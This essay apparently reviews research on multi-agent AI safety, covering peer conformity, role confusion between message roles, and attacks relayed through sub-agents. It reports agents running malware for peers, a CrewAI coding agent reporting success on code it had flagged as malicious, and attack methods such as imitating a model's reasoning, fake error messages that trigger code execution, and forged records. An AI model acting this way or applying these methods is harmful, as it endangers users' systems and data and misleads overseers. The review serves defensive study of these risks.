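In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same, obviously wrong answer. The participants gave that wrong answer about 32% of the time. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a similar test on 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading scripted answers from other models. The table shows how often the models swapped a correct answer for the one their peers gave. MMLU tests general knowledge, GPQA tests difficult science, and SimpleQA tests recall of facts without multiple choice.

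| What the peers wrote | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, with one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. A unanimous group of wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of those on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

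Peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty and slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason, so pressure may not be the main cause of conformity. The models also conformed most on the subjects where they were least accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 MMLU subjects. The models seem to rely on their peers when they have little other information to use.

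Making models harder to persuade can also make them reject valid corrections. An instruction to reflect on the answer helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right. A similar trade-off could affect safety, since an agent that ignores its peers might also ignore one that warns it about a harmful request. Reasoning before answering improved both measures, but only on subjects such as mathematics, where the models could often work out the answer. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) instead trains models to tell reliable peers from misleading ones.

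Group labels can change how often a model conforms to its peers, even when the labels carry no information about who is right. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models wrong answers from seven peers. Without labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. Models told that they belonged to Group Blue conformed 16.4% of the time to a Blue majority and 4.2% of the time to a Green one. Labelling the peers as "safety-aligned" also raised conformity, to 19.6%. An attacker might exploit this in a framework where agents describe themselves.

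With reasoning turned on, the overall rate halved to 6.7%, and the gap between Blue and Green shrank to about three points. This is reassuring for systems built on reasoning models, but developers often give simple jobs to cheaper models that answer without reasoning first.

Adding an honest agent may do little to reduce conformity. In Asch's experiments, one person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found that when a model's own group was wrong, a correct answer from a member of that group made almost no difference. A correct answer from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. This partly conflicts with Hussain and Nielbo's results, in which one correct peer did reduce conformity. Soffer and colleagues also cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which many agents exchanged messages, as a reason to study such influence.

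All these tests use questions with a right answer, so they don't measure whether a group can talk an agent out of refusing. The persuasion experiments that used social proof come closer to measuring this, but in them a user only claimed that other people or models had done something. Refusals can also spread through a group, as happened in some PsySafe conversations.

### Social pressure or apparent evidence?

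If models respond to social pressure, disagreement should affect them even when they can verify that they are right, as it affected Asch's subjects, who could see the lines they were judging. If models instead treat a message as evidence, it should matter much less once they can check it.

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, a paper mainly about delegation, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested whether another agent could persuade 13 models to abandon correct answers. Each model read a short fictional passage and answered a question about it. The other agent then argued for the wrong answer, usually after the passage had been removed. Wang and Mannby varied whether that agent was a peer or an expert and whether it gave a citation. Averaging their counts over the 13 models gives the share of answers that changed from right to wrong with the passage hidden.

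| Who disagreed | Without a citation | With a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Peer | 42.7% | 33.5% |
| Expert | 56.2% | 49.6% |

When the passage was hidden and nobody disagreed, the models changed 13.3% of their answers. When the passage stayed visible and an expert with a citation disagreed, they changed 3.8%, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 13 models to change any. The expert was as insistent as before, so this is good evidence against the explanation that models change their answers simply to agree.

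The expert's title had an effect of its own. GPT-5.5 changed 20 of its 180 answers for an expert and none for a peer. That could be deference, but trusting an expert is also fairly sensible when the model can no longer read the passage. Adding a citation usually made the claim less convincing or made little difference, which is harder to explain. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 168 answers for an expert without a citation and 112 for one with a citation. Perhaps the model treats a reference it can't look up as a reason for doubt, as models seemed to treat certainty in Hussain and Nielbo's tests.

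Wang and Mannby also independently varied whether the model could still see the passage and whether it kept its own reasons for its first answer. Having either one protected the more capable models from an expert's false claim, but weaker models still accepted it. So some of what looks like the effect of pressure may occur because the model no longer has the evidence or reasoning behind its correct answer. This could matter in frameworks that pass on an agent's conclusion without its reasoning.

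The kind of message that works also depends on the model. In a comparison of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol always accepted a forged document but never accepted a peer's bare assertion. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the document 8% of the time and the assertion 51% of the time. Across all 18, models that resisted one tended to be more vulnerable to the other (rank correlation −0.76). According to Wang and Mannby, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) and *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) also attribute such reversals to how models handle evidence. They cite *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) for the finding that a document's relevance affects models far more than its source does.

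For recent models, "apparent evidence" seems to describe most of these results better. The main exception is the Blue and Green labels. Models may have learned from human text that people side with their own group, and may reproduce this behavior without anything like a wish to belong.

It's less clear how far this applies to refusals. A model often can't check who is asking or why, so a claim that the security team has approved a request may work as false evidence that the request is safe. Other framings fit this explanation less well. In the published example for unity, Meincke and colleagues had either a stranger or the model's "sister" ask how to make a drug. Unity prompts raised compliance from 23% to 45%, though a family relationship is little evidence that a request is safe. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to repeat Wang and Mannby's experiment with harmful requests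 and vary whether the model can check the reason it receives.

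## Why a model obeys a message from another agent

A model often receives another agent's message as a user message, as it does in AutoGen, and models are trained to do what users ask. Models also seem to infer who is speaking largely from the style of the text, so labeling the message differently might not change much. It's less clear that models obey other agents more readily than they obey people. A 2025 experiment appears to show this, but its two versions give very different figures, and the gap in the later version is small when all attempts are counted.

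### Four roles and no place for a colleague

A chat model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, its own earlier replies and its tools' output as one sequence of tokens. Tags in the sequence mark where each part begins and which role it belongs to, usually system, user, assistant (the model's own replies) or tool. Models that reason before they answer also have a role for that reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that each role carries a different amount of trust. A model should treat user text as coming from outside and needing a response, tool text as information to use but not obey, and its own reasoning as something to act on.

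None of these roles is meant for another agent, so a framework has to put an inter-agent message in a role designed for something else. AutoGen uses the user role. According to Microsoft's documentation page *autogen agentchat.messages*, the method that prepares a chat message for a model converts it to a "UserMessage". In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._assistant_agent*, the code for AutoGen's standard assistant imports message types for the system, the user, the assistant and the result of a function call, but none for another agent.

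If the coffee company from the AutoGen paper rebuilt its system with this code, the Commander would receive the employee's question, the Writer's code and the Safeguard's verdict all as user messages. It could still tell them apart by their content, but not by their role.

A framework can also let an orchestrator call a sub-agent as a tool. The sub-agent would then normally receive the orchestrator's instruction as a user message, while the orchestrator would receive the sub-agent's report as a tool result. A message's authority would therefore depend on which of the two agents sent it.

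### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to rank the roles, a ranking researchers call the instruction hierarchy. Ye and colleagues trace the training method to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues. System prompts outrank user messages, which outrank tool results, and the model shouldn't follow instructions in tool results at all. If a system prompt limits a model to cooking and a user asks about car repairs, the model should stick to cooking. If a tool returns a recipe page that contains an instruction to email the user's contacts, the model should treat that line as part of the page.

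This ranking has no separate place for another agent, so an agent's message gets the rank of whatever role the framework chose for it. Neither of the likely roles, user or tool, fits very well. If the message has the user role, an agent that has just read a hostile web page can give orders with a user's authority. If it has the tool role, a planner's legitimate instructions should count only as information, and the programmer agent would have no reason to start work. A better ranking would probably depend on each agent's job, since a planner should be able to direct a programmer but not the other way round.

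The hierarchy determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. It doesn't make harmful requests acceptable, so a model should refuse to write malware even for a user. The user role therefore explains why a model generally follows another agent's instructions, but not why it would do something for an agent that it would refuse to do for a person. Rank matters more when the harm depends on who is asking. Uploading a private file is theft unless its owner wants it uploaded, so a model that mistakes a stranger for the owner may comply.

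Models don't follow the ranking reliably. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. They also cite a finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. In their own measurements, models treated text less like a system prompt the later it came in the sequence, which may explain that finding. Adding system tags made no difference. A safety rule near the end of a long role prompt may therefore carry less weight than its author expects.

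### Judging the speaker by style

To find out which role a model assigns to a piece of text, whatever its tag, Ye and colleagues built what they call role probes. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in each of five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They recorded the model's activations and trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from them. The words were identical under every tag, so the classifier could learn only what the tags themselves changed. For each token *t*, the probe gives a probability for every role, such as:

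*Userness(t) = P(user | h(t))*

Here *h(t)* is the model's activations at that token. There are matching scores for the other roles.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening, with the open model gpt-oss-20b. Under the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. With all the tags removed, it scored 83%, and with the whole conversation inside user tags, it still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. They then put the users' words from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. On four models, these words still scored between 76% and 88% as user text.

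The probes were trained only on tags, yet they responded to style. This suggests that a model represents "tagged as user" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way, and that style has more influence when the two conflict. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

They designed an attack to exploit it, in which the attacker adds a passage that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. A model normally acts on its own reasoning without questioning it, so if it mistakes the passage for its own, it should comply. They tested six OpenAI models from 2025 on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. They also tested an agent asked to summarise a web page, and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded a secret file.

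| Test | Success rate without the imitation | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: two gpt-oss models and o4-mini | 0–4% | over 80% |
| Harmful requests: three GPT-5 models | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| Agent with a secret file | 0–2% (26% for gpt-oss-20b) | 56–70% |

The average success rate for harmful requests was about 60%. Two variations suggest that the style of the passage mattered much more than its argument. Absurd reasons for complying worked almost as well (60%) as plausible ones (63%). When another model reworded the passages to keep the argument but remove the style of the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

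The probe scores also predicted which attacks would work before the model generated any text. Among 626 attacks on harmful requests, those whose imitation scored as least like reasoning succeeded 9% of the time, and those that scored as most like reasoning succeeded 90% of the time. Half of these attacks were the reworded versions, so part of this trend simply reflects that rewording makes the attack fail.

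A second test is more convincing because it kept the harmful command the same. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 different introductions to the command, some of which claimed that the text came from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts on an agent. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time where it scored highest. The trend also held among introductions that all claimed to be from the user, so the probe scores reflected more than that claim.

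Ye and colleagues conclude that role boundaries vanish inside the model, which goes a little further than their evidence. This kind of probe finds one strong signal, and the model might keep a separate, weaker record of the real tag. Ordinary injections, which imitate a user inside tool output, also failed at least 98% of the time on all but one of the models. Ye and colleagues think the models had memorised common attacks, which is plausible, but a model that partly relied on the tags would give the same result. They probed four models of up to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may not work the same way.

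### What role confusion would mean for a team

The main experiments in this work tested single models and single agents, so applying the results to a team requires some inference. An orchestrator's instruction reads like something a user would type. If style influences a model more than role tags do, moving that instruction from the user role to the tool role would reduce its authority only slightly. Changing the role that AutoGen assigns might therefore improve security less than it seems to.

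When two agents run on the same model, their messages share a style, so one agent may also represent the other's conclusion as its own earlier words or reasoning. It would then be more likely to act on the conclusion than to check it. Running role probes on messages between agents would test this, especially if the test compared pairs of agents that share a model with pairs that don't.

A framework could put a label above each message stating which agent wrote it and how far to trust it. Such a label might work, since the introductions in the second test changed how the models represented the command. But an attacker who can get text into the message can write a similar label.

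### The peer-request experiment

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to make agents install malware on isolated test machines. They delivered the harmful command in three ways: directly to an agent that had a terminal, hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, or through a first agent that retrieved the document and asked a second agent, which had the terminal, to run the command. The attack succeeded if the malware ran and connected back to the researchers' machine.

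The often-cited figures of 82.4% for requests from a peer and 41.2% for direct requests come from an earlier version of the paper. The table compares that version with the current one, and its last column is calculated from the individual results in the current paper's appendix.

| Route | Earlier version: models that ran the malware | Current version: models that ran it at least once | Current version: share of all attempts |
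|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% (7 of 17) | 94.4% (17 of 18) | about 74% |
| Document | 52.9% (9 of 17) | 83.3% (15 of 18) | about 58% |
| Peer agent | 82.4% (14 of 17) | 100% (18 of 18) | about 81% |

The earlier version also gives a third set of figures: 46.2%, 69.2% and 84.6%. These would fit 6, 9 and 11 models out of 13, so they may be left over from a smaller test.

The two versions differ so much because Lupinacci and colleagues changed the test. In the earlier version, they tested the direct route by giving the agent the infected document's text and asking it to run the command only if nothing looked malicious. A model just told to look for danger is more likely to find it, and the description of the peer route includes no such request. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between 41.2% and 82.4%.

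For the current version, Lupinacci and colleagues dropped one model, added two, and tried six prompts on each model by each route. The prompts combined two manipulative messages with three forms of the command. They counted a model as vulnerable if any of the six worked, so one successful prompt counts the same as six. This raises all the figures and hides most of the differences between routes.

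Across all attempts, requests from a peer agent succeeded about seven percentage points more often than direct requests, compared with 41 points in the earlier version. Most models complied about equally often with both. Three models that resisted direct requests account for the gap. In six attempts of each kind, Claude 4 Opus ran the malware twice when asked directly and five times when asked by a peer. The counts were one and four for Claude 4 Sonnet, and zero and four for Llama 4.

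Llama 4 also resisted all six attempts through documents, so it best fits the paper's main claim that models which resist other routes will obey a peer. In the paper's earlier version, six models fitted that description, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In the current version, only Llama 4 resisted both other routes completely.

Even with Llama 4, the sender may not explain why the model obeyed. The direct prompts surrounded the command with urgent or disguised wording, while the peer passed on the bare command. A model might refuse the direct prompt because the wording looks suspicious, whoever sent it. The second agent's system prompt also told it that other agents would ask it to complete specific operations. To isolate the effect of the sender, a researcher would have to send the same bare command under the same system prompt, once from a person and once from an agent.

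Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser safety rules to other agents than to people. Their results suggest this for a few models but don't show it in general. In the earlier version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the malware when it came by either of the other two routes but refused it when it came from another agent. All the models tested date from 2025 or before, so the results are also weak evidence of how current models treat other agents.

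A smaller test had the opposite result. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool that could only check whether a given machine was reachable, and hid the harmful command in the address. All three models they tried passed the command to the tool when it came directly or through a document. None did when a peer sent it, because the second agent acted as a filter, picking out the address and ignoring the rest. When they used a different tool that could legitimately start other programs, the attack through a peer worked on all three models again.

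The second agent seems to do whatever fits its job and tools, which would explain these results more simply than special trust in its peers. For example, it runs commands when that is its job, and looks for an address when its job is to check one.

### Isn't obedience the point?

A sub-agent that runs commands for other agents has to follow their instructions to be useful. It usually doesn't have access to the user's request and the plan, which the orchestrator has seen. If it questioned every instruction, it would often object to things it didn't understand, and the team would get nothing done. On this view, the agents in the peer-request experiment were mostly working as intended.

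I'd put the line somewhere else, between instructions that need context and instructions that don't.

The objection is convincing when a sub-agent lacks the context to judge a request, as when an orchestrator asks it to delete a folder that might be important. It's much weaker for a command that installs hidden malware, which is harmful whatever the plan is. Models already follow users' instructions while refusing some of them, and they don't need to obey other agents more than that for delegation to work.

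Trust can also cost something when nobody sends a harmful command. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Xu, Qi and colleagues had one agent ask another for help with a task that involved sensitive data. For example, a project manager agent preparing a budget needs the team's total pay, and the agent with the records could give just the total or add everyone's names and salaries. The researchers set the second agent's trust in the first at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured the over-exposure rate:

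*OER = (conversations that revealed more than the task needed) / (all conversations)*

One study ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, using four models and three frameworks, including AutoGen. Higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks but also made them reveal more sensitive data. Splitting up that data and adding a guardian agent both reduced the exposure.

This partly supports the objection, since agents also did less work when trust was lower. But part of the result is built into the experiment. Xu and colleagues set the trust level by changing how strictly the agent refuses and how much detail it gives, so we'd expect an agent with a high trust level to reveal more. The experiment is better evidence that the trade-off varies between models and frameworks than that trust causes it.

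### How often agents check each other

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses a more natural test, in which agents decide for themselves how much to trust a colleague. Four agents play an escape game. Each solves one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers to make a password. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. It can spend one of its four coins to check a colleague's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers in a round, the game kills an agent at random.

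Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it made mistakes. Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked when it remembered earlier games than when it started each game with no memory. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Change | Partner wrong in the first game only |
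|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four larger models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks when the scripted partner was reliable. The two smaller models reduced their checks less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the drop for GPT-5.4 mini is statistically significant. The counts cover checks on the whole team, so they measure trust in the team as much as trust in one partner.

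A partner's early mistake usually made the models check more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as often as it did with no memory, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it did with a perfect partner. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also directed more of their checks at the partner that had failed, with GPT-5.1 raising that share from 7% to 48%.

The timing of mistakes also mattered. When a partner made two mistakes in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that partner. When the two mistakes came four games apart, the share was 24%, the same as for a partner that never failed.

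Checking more didn't make a team safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and survived 43.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of Gemini's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen argues that developers therefore shouldn't require agents to check each other as much as possible. That seems right where delay is harmful, but the game was designed to penalize delay. A wrong password also kills only the agent that volunteers it, whereas a harmful command can damage everything the system has access to.

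The scripted partner made mistakes in simple arithmetic, and there was no attacker. Chen ran only five series of games per model with the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that an attacker would benefit from taking over an agent with a good record, because other agents would be checking it less by then. Spacing out the harmful messages might also keep suspicion low. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.51 checks in the other games of the series, about half as many as it made with no memory. Those games include the three before the mistakes, so it may have checked more than that afterwards.

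## Untrusted content relayed by a sub-agent

An attacker can steer a multi-agent system through a file or web page, without changing any role prompt or intercepting any message. One agent reads the planted text and reports it, and the others act on the report. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but teams of agents built on it ran such code in 58% to 90% of attempts after reading a web page. In a late 2026 experiment, forged records misled Claude Code and Codex much more often when a weaker model read the files for the main one. That experiment tested whether models believe false evidence, not whether they produce forbidden output. The weaker reader also seems to be the main cause of the increase, since delegating to an equally strong model did almost no harm.

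### A false error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked systems whose users wanted nothing harmful. In the simplest case, a user asks to see the contents of a file, and the orchestrator passes the job to an agent that reads files. The file contains malicious code and a fake error message, which falsely indicates that the system has to run the file to read it. The file reader reports the fake error as its result. The orchestrator, still trying to finish the job, tells another agent to run the file, and the code gives the attacker control of the machine.

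Triedman and colleagues distinguish between data, which is the content agents work on, and metadata, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide what to do next, and a good one tries another approach when a step fails. The attack disguises data as metadata, exploiting the same flexibility that makes these systems useful.

The tests covered three arrangements of AutoGen's agents. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task, Selector has an orchestrator without that record, and Round-Robin gives the agents turns in a fixed order. The tests also covered CrewAI, another open-source framework, and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter, which runs code in a notebook and is different from the simulated software company used in the earlier experiments. In the main test, a web page led the system to download a second file and open or run it.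 The design called for 60 attempts for each combination of system and model, and an attempt succeeded if the system ran the malicious code.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary injection | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
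| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

The paper's headline range of 45% to 64% comes from averages for each system, which don't always match the results for individual models. For Round-Robin, the four models' results average about 77%, but the published average is 58%.

GPT-4o refused 72% of the direct requests and never ran the code, and GPT-4o mini refused 86% and ran it 6% of the time. The two Gemini models never refused and ran it about 40% of the time. The OpenAI results are therefore much better evidence that the attack gets around refusals. All four models date from 2024.

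Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked, so Triedman and colleagues conclude that they have found a different kind of attack, aimed at the coordination between agents. But it's still a prompt injection, because the instructions are hidden in a file. The ordinary injections in their comparison used three templates that other researchers had already published, and models may have learned to resist those. The results show that a plausible error message works better than those templates, but not how much the extra agents contributed, because the comparison didn't include a single agent that could both read the file and run code.

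The success rate also depended on the form of the attack. Attacks using a file already on the user's computer worked 58% to 77% of the time in AutoGen and CrewAI but only 3% of the time in MetaGPT. When a single web page held both the false error and the code, the rate in AutoGen fell to about 20%. Screenshots of the text worked slightly more often, at 27% to 36%.

In some runs, one agent's refusal didn't protect the system. An AutoGen coding agent declined to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and put warnings beside it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In these cases, the warnings never reached the agent that decided to run the code.

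### How relayed text gains credibility

Part of this problem is an example of what computer security researchers call a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user allows an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the read-only restriction. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify which agent made the request, but not that the request began in a stranger's email.

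When a sub-agent relays a request from untrusted content, the orchestrator loses information that would help it judge the request. It receives a report in its own sub-agent's words, when it might otherwise have received an email from a stranger. Role confusion could make the report even more convincing.

Even a faithful report can make a claim sound better supported than it was. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated an attack by adding one sentence praising an invented Mexican restaurant to a Reddit search result, without changing the real page. Co-STORM, a system whose agents discuss a topic and then write a report, described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page. Across several topics, when the search returned the altered text, adding as few as 13 words to one result put the planted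 name in 38% to 51% of reports. The planted text did not need to contain instructions for the agents.

Paraphrasing can also hide an attack from a model that would have caught the original. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested an orchestrator with two sub-agents, one that queried a staff database and one that sent emails. They planted instructions in the public part of the database. These were meant to make the system email employees' social security numbers to an outsider when a user with access to private records asked an ordinary question.

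With Claude Sonnet 4 in every role, none of the 3,000 attempts succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the sub-agents, between one in 16 and one in 6 attempts succeeded, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. This was only slightly safer than using GPT-4.1 mini throughout. GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator had no direct sign of an attack. When Naik and colleagues swapped the models, making GPT-4.1 mini the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 the sub-agents, at most one in 84 attempts succeeded.

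Information can also get lost when an orchestrator delegates to sub-agents. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) found that an orchestrator can hide a task's harmful purpose by giving out one small step at a time. In one example, the orchestrator identified a request as malicious, but the sub-agent carried it out because it had received only its own part.

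### Forged records in Claude Code and Codex

The main experiment in Wang and Mannby's paper put forged records among files that a coding tool had to search. Each of the 180 questions concerned an invented fact, such as who had designed a treaty, and offered two answers. A genuine record giving the right answer was always among the files. The forgeries supported the wrong answer, but most had two warning signs: they were older than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. Wang and Mannby counted an error when a system answered correctly without the forgery but chose the forged answer with it.

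The three forgeries were a note signed by a senior archivist claiming that people had misread the record, a correction notice, and a set of later sources repeating the false claim. A combined attack used all three in a store of 35 files. In Claude Code, the main model was Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the main model was GPT-5.6-sol and the weaker sub-agent was GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives the number of errors out of 180.

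| Product and forgery | Main model reads the files | Weaker model works alone | Weaker sub-agent reads for main model | Equal sub-agent reads for main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code, correction without warning signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
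| Codex, combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, correction without warning signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, repeated claim | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Wang and Mannby emphasise that the main models made only two errors in 1,080 trials when they read the files themselves. That total excludes the forgeries on which a main model did badly alone. Codex accepted the correction in 172 cases and the combined forgery in 99 without delegating, so a sub-agent could add few errors. Codex made no errors on the repeated claim, with or without a sub-agent.

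Delegation did the most harm when the main model would have noticed a forgery that the weaker model often missed. When Wang and Mannby removed the warning signs from the forged correction, both products accepted it almost every time, whichever model read the files. Nothing in the store marked the correction as false, so accepting it was hardly a failure of judgement.

They conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. The results with the archivist's note fit this fairly well. Haiku made 22 errors alone, and Claude Code made 20 when Haiku read for Opus. But with the combined forgery, Haiku made 136 errors alone and the whole system made 75, so the system was considerably safer than Haiku, though much less safe than Opus.

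Haiku and the system also often got different questions wrong. Haiku missed 22 questions when it worked alone with the archivist's note. The system missed only 5 of those, plus 15 that Haiku had answered correctly. Chance explains some of this difference, because repeated runs of the same question disagreed 13% of the time. A weaker reader seems to raise the system's error rate without determining which questions the system gets wrong.

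### Delegation or a weaker reader?

To check whether delegation alone garbles information, Wang and Mannby repeated the experiment with no forgeries in the store, and neither product made any errors in 180 questions. Using an equally strong sub-agent also kept errors close to zero. In a simpler harness they wrote, the repeated claim caused no errors in 540 trials when the main model read the files, 11 in 540 when an equally strong sub-agent read them, and 553 in 900 when a weaker one did.

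Wang and Mannby also compared eight pairings of models in that harness. The five pairings with a weaker sub-agent each led to 92 to 148 errors out of 180, while the three with an equal one each led to one to six. They describe the effect as growing steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker. Yet gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, caused more errors than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo, so a sub-agent's care with evidence may matter more than its general ability.

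The sub-agent also had a different task. When the main model read the files itself, it had to choose between two named answers, but when it delegated the reading, it usually had the sub-agent summarize them. Wang and Mannby tried giving the sub-agent the original question in their own harness, but the paper gives no figures for this control. They couldn't run it in the commercial products.

How a report is delivered affects whether models accept it. Models accepted the same false report in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when Wang and Mannby delivered it as a sub-agent's tool result, but in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a peer. Models may rely heavily on tool results for facts, even though they shouldn't follow instructions in them.

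Wang and Mannby ran both products without changing their code or built-in prompts, but they forced the main model to delegate. In Claude Code, they removed the main model's file tools, so Opus couldn't open a record even if Haiku's report looked suspicious. In Codex, they could only instruct the main model to delegate. In ordinary use, either main model might check the files itself, so these error rates probably overstate the risk for a user who lets it do so.

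The risk also depends on whether the product uses a weaker sub-agent. In October 2025, an Anthropic product manager said that Haiku 4.5 ran Explore, the sub-agent that searches files in Claude Code (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's English documentation now describes a cheaper model for Explore as an option users can configure, but the Chinese documentation lists Haiku as Explore's model. It's therefore unclear how many users have the setup that Wang and Mannby tested.

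### Warnings that don't reach the orchestrator

Claude Code gives access to the sub-agent's reports, so Wang and Mannby could see what Opus received. Opus pointed out the missing catalogue information in all 180 trials when it read the combined forgery itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. The comparison below uses the published counts and those we can calculate from them.

| What reached Opus | Trials | Errors |
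|---|---|---|
| The original files | 180 | 1 (0.6%) |
| A report that mentioned the missing information | 96 | 21 (22%) |
| A report that left it out | 84 | 54 (64%) |

Losing the warning seems to explain only part of the harm, because Opus made many more errors when the report included a warning than when it saw the record itself. Even that part is uncertain, since Haiku chose what to include and may have left out the warning mostly when the forgery was more convincing.

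The results for the archivist's note are less clear. Opus detected the missing information in 179 of 180 trials, and Haiku's reports mentioned it in 55. The system made four errors in those 55 trials and 16 in the other 125, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Explore keeps search results out of the main conversation, which leaves more room for the rest of the task. Returning only a summary is useful when a search turns up dozens of irrelevant files, but it also removes details whose importance only the main model might recognise.

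Wang and Mannby suspect that delegation also reduces checking. With the combined forgery, Opus averaged 6.3 rounds of tool use when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They present the reduction in checking as a hypothesis because delegation changed both the amount of checking and the information available. Removing the file tools makes the counts even harder to interpret. A better test would keep delegation the same and vary only whether the orchestrator had to look up one original record.

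The effect also appeared in three other kinds of file store: an issue tracker, a lab notebook and an archive of policies. There, the main model made no errors in 59 trials without delegation, compared with 32 in 60 after delegation. The effect didn't appear in a code repository, where a quick search could settle the question. This exception is important for tools used mainly for code, though the paper gives no figures for that test.

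Explicit instructions to automated readers also failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. Their successful forgeries misled the models without getting past any refusal, so they weren't jailbreaks. The experiment didn't test whether false evidence of permission could make a model less likely to refuse.

### Keeping data out of instructions

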